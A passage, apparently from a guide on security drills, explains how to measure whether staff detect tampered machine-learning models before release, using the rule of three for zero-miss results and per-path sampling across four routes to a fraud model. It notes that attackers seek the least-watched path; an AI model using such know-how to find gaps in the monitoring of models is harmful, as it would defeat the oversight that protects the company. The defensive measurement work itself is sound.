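The company should compare these times with its release deadline. If the testers make 20 changes and the staff notice 17, but only 12 before the release job runs, the staff noticed 85% of the changes but could have kept only 60% of the altered models out of service. The three misses have to stay in the timing results, marked as still unnoticed when the drill ended, because leaving them out would make the average response look faster than it was.

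Perfect results need careful reading as well. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate that is still possible | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
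| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A team that catches all ten changes in a drill might still miss one real change in four. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real attacks. If the testers replace the same model file 30 times and the same rule catches it each time, they have learned almost nothing about the other rules.

An attacker will look for the path the company watches least, so the average miss rate across all paths can be misleading. To show a miss rate below 5% on each of the four paths to the fraud model, the testers would need to make about 60 varied changes per path without a miss, or 240 in total. Software can make most of the changes, but people have to respond to the alerts, so the company would probably spread the drill over a year and start with the paths where a miss would do the most harm.
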